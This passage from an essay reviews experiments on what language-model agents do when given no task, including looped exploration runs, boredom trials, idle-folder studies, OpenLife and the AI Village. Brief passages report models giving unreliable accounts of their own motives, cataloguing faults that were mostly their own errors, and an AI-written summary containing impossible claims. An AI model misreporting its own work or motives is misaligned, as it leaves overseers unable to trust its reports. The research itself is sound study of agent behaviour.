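| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5.3 | 7.7 |

One of o3's runs began with ant colonies, which find short routes by laying down and following chemical trails. In the third to fifth cycles, the model proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark routes to avoid, and turned the idea into an algorithm. It worked out the mathematics for a simple case with two paths and wrote a simulation. It couldn't run the program, so it spent the last cycle reasoning through the code line by line and found four bugs.

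Szeider asked each model to rate its experience, not its agency, from 1 (none at all) to 10 (as rich as a human's). He then gave each model the other models' histories as if they were its own and asked again. This gave 108 ratings across six models and 18 histories. The models agreed very little, with a correlation of 0.23. Grok 4 rated itself 1 on its own runs but 9.3 on average when given Claude Sonnet 4's histories.

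What a model writes about its motives may not be reliable. In one run, Gemini predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its notes instead, and explained that it had felt "a strong internal pull" to read them. Szeider (2026), in the lecture *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, described a follow-up that casts doubt on such explanations. Four models had to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt, and report each time how unpleasant the situation was. When they used a tool that claimed to restore their "equilibrium" but did nothing, the reported unpleasantness fell by 1.17 points on a 7-point scale. A tool with a neutral description had little effect. The task was still impossible, though the soothing words may have changed something inside the models, as a placebo can in people.

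### How much of the activity the prompt requested

Szeider's prompt set no task, but it described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and added that "you must proactively choose what to explore." Szeider also used a template to request reflection and a plan in each cycle. The instructions thus partly prescribed the activity and left only the choice of subject to the model.

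Even that choice was not entirely free, because the rest of the prompt was about the model's cycles, its memory and the operator who hosted it. A person who woke in an empty room and found a note explaining how her memory worked would probably think about her memory too. This could explain some of the philosophy, but it doesn't explain o3's choice of ants.

The operator's replies also had some influence on the runs. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator answered that the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and Gemini chose emergence as its first topic. When Claude Opus 4.1 asked about the "win condition" of their exchange, the operator replied that the game could not be infinite because he was mortal, and Opus then made finitude its closing theme. Opus and Sonnet sent the operator about eight messages per run on average, while o3 sent fewer than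 one, so o3's runs are better evidence of what a model does by itself.

The consistency between runs is harder to interpret. Three of the six models repeated one pattern in all three runs. If every run had drawn its pattern at random from the overall mix of 7, 4 and 7, a given model would do this about 13% of the time, and three or more models would do it only about 3% of the time. But this calculation treats the runs as independent, and Szeider used sampling temperatures between 0 and 0.2. At temperatures that low, the software almost always picks the most probable token, so three runs from the same prompt are closer to one run repeated than to three separate trials.

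Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, however, because Grok 4 ran at a temperature of 0 and still showed all three patterns. The categories are a little loose. Szeider counted one Grok run as a project because the model built a framework for simulating emotions, but he noted its philosophical undertones.

Szeider thinks the patterns probably come from training data and architecture rather than self-awareness. That is plausible, but it matters more whether a model would have kept its interest with a different prompt, operator or set of notes, and the experiment did not test this. Ten cycles are also too few to show whether a model would ever tire of its subject.

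### Idle models that repeat themselves

A model that has to set its own tasks may run out of new ones. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) ran Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in a loop where it proposed a task, solved it and saved a summary to a file for the next run. It could also read and write other files, including its own source code.

The model was good at following detailed instructions. When a user asked which prompt template the agent used, it searched the folder, found the main program and traced the template from there. It predicted the user's next question by finding the list of questions in the code. But it gave up early on vague requests. It also failed when a question addressed it as "you", apparently because it did not connect itself with the program it was reading.

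Without a user, the model solved its own tasks well but chose them badly. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to test for perfect numbers, all common exercises in programming courses. When it failed to record that it had finished a task, it often proposed the same one again. It explored its folder only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. When a user asked for more novelty, the next task was more novel, but the model didn't save the advice and soon lost it. Nachkov and colleagues think training could fix much of this, because models have been trained extensively to solve tasks but probably not to choose them.

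Larger models can get stuck too. In informal trials described in *Does AI Get Bored?*, the blogger Tim Kellogg told various models that they had ten hours and nothing to do. His program measured the time by how much text the model had written. If a model had used 30,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget, the program replied only that 7 hours remained.

Most models fell into what Kellogg calls collapse, a long series of nearly identical messages. DeepSeek V3 repeatedly asked what the countdown was for and how it could help. Kimi K2 sometimes drew one clock face after another. DeepSeek R1 sometimes escaped by writing pages of calculations about the remaining time, then collapsed again. GPT-5 did best. In one conversation, it planned to invent a programming language, write a five-part story and practise memory exercises, and then did all three. Kellogg suspects that training on long tasks with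 tools helps models escape collapse, but he could not test this.

Kellogg suggests that collapse is something like boredom, but in one respect it is the opposite, because a collapsed model keeps doing the same thing instead of looking for something else. R1's escapes are closer to boredom, though R1 always returned to the clock.

The set-up may also have caused some of the repetition. Kellogg's countdown arrived where a user's message normally goes, and developers train chatbots to treat such messages as requests, so a model that keeps asking how it can help is doing what its training rewarded. Szeider's models instead received their own notes, with a reminder that no user would read them. Of the two models used in both experiments, GPT-5 built things each time, while Claude Opus 4.1 spent ten cycles on philosophy in Szeider's experiment and mostly collapsed in Kellogg's.

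### Larger experiments from 2026

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) comes closest to a controlled replication. Kozachek and Srivastava gave ten models a folder of invented records from a public service, such as a hospital planning its wards or a city dividing up a budget. The records contained work to do, including overdue reviews and figures that didn't match. Only the model could change the folder, so no new event could prompt it to act. Each run lasted up to 50 turns, and the model could end it at any time.

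Kozachek and Srivastava used three open-ended prompts: "Do what you want," "You have no assigned task," and an invitation to explore and decide what to do. Across 1,800 runs with these prompts, the models read the records 97% of the time but produced a document or set themselves a task only 19% of the time. In 80% of runs, the model wrote no file and carried on until it ran out of turns or time. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, 86% of runs produced something. The open-ended prompts had similar results in an almost empty folder, where 16% of runs produced something.

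These models took far less initiative than Szeider's, but the two experiments measured different things. Here, a model that spent ten cycles on philosophy and ended with no file would count as idle. Most of the ten models were also small or fairly old. When Kozachek and Srivastava later tried the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one of the outstanding problems in 87% of its runs, while no other model did so in more than 20%. The models also had no way to ask anyone a question, although in about a third of the open-ended runs they wrote that they needed an instruction.

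In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Changkun Ou (2026) gave coding models an empty computer and told them to decide what to do. Over 42 rounds, Claude built and extended Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die. OpenAI's Codex built a to-do list. Ou restarted the experiment several times on a fresh machine, and each model chose the same project every time, though Claude changed programming languages. Both programs eventually became too tangled to maintain.

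Ou then added one guideline, which told Claude to spend about 80% of its effort improving existing work and 20% exploring. Without it, Claude had kept adding shallow features. With it, Claude stayed in the same field but moved on to more advanced mathematics. Ou points out that giving a model an empty computer with a terminal strongly encourages it to write code, and that he did not control the sampling temperature.

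### Weeks and months in the open world

Two projects have run models for much longer. In OpenLife, Masumori and his colleagues ran six looped models for about twelve weeks, with long-term memory, internet access and a budget that each call reduced. The models had no assigned task but were supposed to keep themselves running, and a model that ran out of money would stop.

At first the models mostly reacted to messages. The default prompt described each one as a personal assistant with "no independent goals" and instructed it to stay silent when idle. In late April 2026 the researchers removed those instructions and described the models as artificial life instead. The share of spontaneous messages then rose steeply. The researchers counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, so a late reply could also qualify. They made other changes too, and they admit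 that they cannot cleanly separate spontaneous behaviour from the effect of the new description.

Each model started with a budget of $600, and none earned enough to survive. From May, the researchers paid them an allowance of $15 a day. One model, called sami, sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5. Masumori concludes that a language model is much better at solving a problem it is given than at finding the problems it must solve to keep going.

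In OpenLife, sami and another system, uro, both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but sami mainly wrote essays while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. This difference must have come from their histories, notes or set-ups. The measured distinctness of the six systems' self-directed writing rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, and stayed well above its starting level.

The other long-running project is the AI Village, in which the research group AI Digest gives models their own computers and a group chat. The organisers usually set a goal, but in some weeks they have let the models choose their own. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* reports that in August 2025 one model played the number puzzle 2048, another wrote an eight-part newsletter, and several spent much of the week documenting software faults that were probably their own mistakes. In October the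 organisers asked the models to avoid documents and bug reports. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 then made six pieces of computer-generated art, spending about 40 turns on a single error in the first.

In December, two Gemini models went back to cataloguing faults, until an organiser told them that most were their own errors. One immediately dropped its "Atlas of Friction" (AI Digest, *Each agent*, 2025). By February 2026, newer models were building a 487-event interactive timeline of the village's history, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays (AI Digest, *Pick your own goal*, 2026).

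The models had less freedom in these weeks than it may seem, because the organisers asked each one to choose a goal, which is itself an assignment, and in February urged them not to "sleep, wait, or monitor." A language model also wrote the published summaries, and they contain mistakes. According to the August summary, Claude Opus 4 was playing the game 2048 and made its first 512 tile days before its first 128 tile, which is impossible because players make a 512 by merging smaller tiles. The AI Village team calls its results "existence proofs" rather than controlled measurements. The village runs only one copy of each model, with one memory, so nobody can tell whether Gemini's interest in faults came from the model or from its old notes about them.

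Even so, some tendencies appear in several settings. Claude models often turn to consciousness and emergence. Opus 4.1 did so in Szeider's experiment, and in one run it investigated the Game of Life, which Ou's Claude built every time. In the December week, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to people about AI consciousness, which Claude models also favoured in Tagliabue and Dung's preference experiment. OpenAI's models tend to build practical things. Because the prompts, tools and experimenters varied, this agreement is better evidence of a real difference between models than Szeider's three runs per model. But the tendency is easily overridden. When Claude Sonnet 4 had access to hospital or budget records, it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped.

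### Persistence, cost and novelty

A tendency to pick certain subjects isn't by itself a desire or curiosity. A model that wants to finish a project should return to it after an interruption and give something up to finish it. A curious model should lose interest in what it has already learned.

None of these studies tested persistence by deliberately interrupting a model and comparing the result with an uninterrupted run. The AI Village has many accidental interruptions, and the results vary. The model o3 kept trying to repair a program for fetching NASA's astronomy pictures despite at least eight failed runs, while Gemini abandoned its atlas after one message. That may have been reasonable, since Gemini had just learned that the faults were mostly imaginary. According to AI Digest, the models kept fixing the online shops they had built for a competition during a two-day holiday in July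 2025. An assigned goal can evidently outlast the assignment, though the shops were also the main subject of the models' notes.

Researchers have studied cost even less. Every action in OpenLife cost money, and the models sometimes responded by saving or waiting. But OpenLife did not vary the price of one activity relative to another, as Tagliabue and Dung did with their rooms, so we can't tell from the results how much sami would have paid to keep writing.

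Kozachek and Srivastava measured something close to novelty. Across all their scenarios, including those with an assigned task, the models spent 27% of turns rereading files and only 8% reading one of the service's records for the first time. One run of Mistral Small on turn 50 reopened the file it had opened on turn 1. Since the files never changed, rereading them could rarely teach the model anything, and a system that rewarded itself for learning progress would soon have stopped. But the models had no information that the files would stay the same, and checking a file again can be sensible. Claude Sonnet 4 often read everything once and then stopped, which looks more like the behavior of a system that seeks new information, or of one that treats the job as finished.

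For one week, the AI Village organisers asked the models to complete as many games as possible. When the organisers repeated the exercise without the group chat, each model stuck with the first game it found. The models' earlier switching between games may therefore have depended on seeing in the chat what the others were playing.

### Controls for the wording of the prompt

The simplest control is to change only the wording of the prompt, which Kozachek and Srivastava did with two small models. "It is entirely up to you what you do" and "There is currently no task for you to complete" mean much the same as their original prompts, but the share of runs in which Llama 3.1 8B produced something varied between 30% and 100% depending on the wording and the scenario. In the education scenario, Qwen2.5 7B wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, in none under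 one rewording and in all of them under another. Wording therefore strongly affects how much a model does, but perhaps has less effect on the kind of output it produces. Llama's files were always empty boilerplate, and what Qwen wrote usually agreed with the records.

All of those prompts were neutral about what kind of thing the model was. A stronger test would give the same model several prompts that encourage different behaviour. One could call it an explorer, another an engineer and a third an assistant that is free to rest, while a fourth could describe only the tools. If Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in 19 of 20 runs under every prompt, the tendency would come from the model. If the figure fell to 2 of 20 under the engineering prompt, Szeider's result would depend a good deal on his wording.

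The model would also need a way to end the run, since a loop that always calls it again never lets it stay silent. Using fixed operator replies, or no operator, would prevent an operator's chance remark from becoming the model's next topic. Running each prompt at least 20 times at an ordinary sampling temperature would show how much a model's behavior varies. The people sorting the runs shouldn't know which model or prompt produced them.

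Another control would separate the effect of the model from the effect of its notes. Szeider swapped models after the tenth cycle and asked only for a rating, but an experimenter could swap them after the fifth and let the run continue. If GPT-5 inherited Opus's reflections and kept reflecting, the notes would be driving the activity, whereas if it soon turned them into a spreadsheet, the model would be driving it. OpenLife suggests that notes can matter a lot over twelve weeks, so the experimenter should test swaps at several points.

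An experimenter should also ask each model, in a separate conversation, to write a story about an AI with free time. If Opus's fictional AI contemplates its own nature and GPT-5's draws up a project plan, the looped models may be acting out the same stories. The experimenter could then use the test for role-playing here too, by deleting the main file halfway through a project, offering an easier activity, and seeing whether the model rebuilds the file or only writes that it is sad to have lost it.

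None of this would be very expensive. Kozachek and Srivastava's 2,400 scenario runs cost about $120, or 5 cents each. Even if a run with a stronger model cost fifty times as much, 1,000 runs would cost about $2,500.
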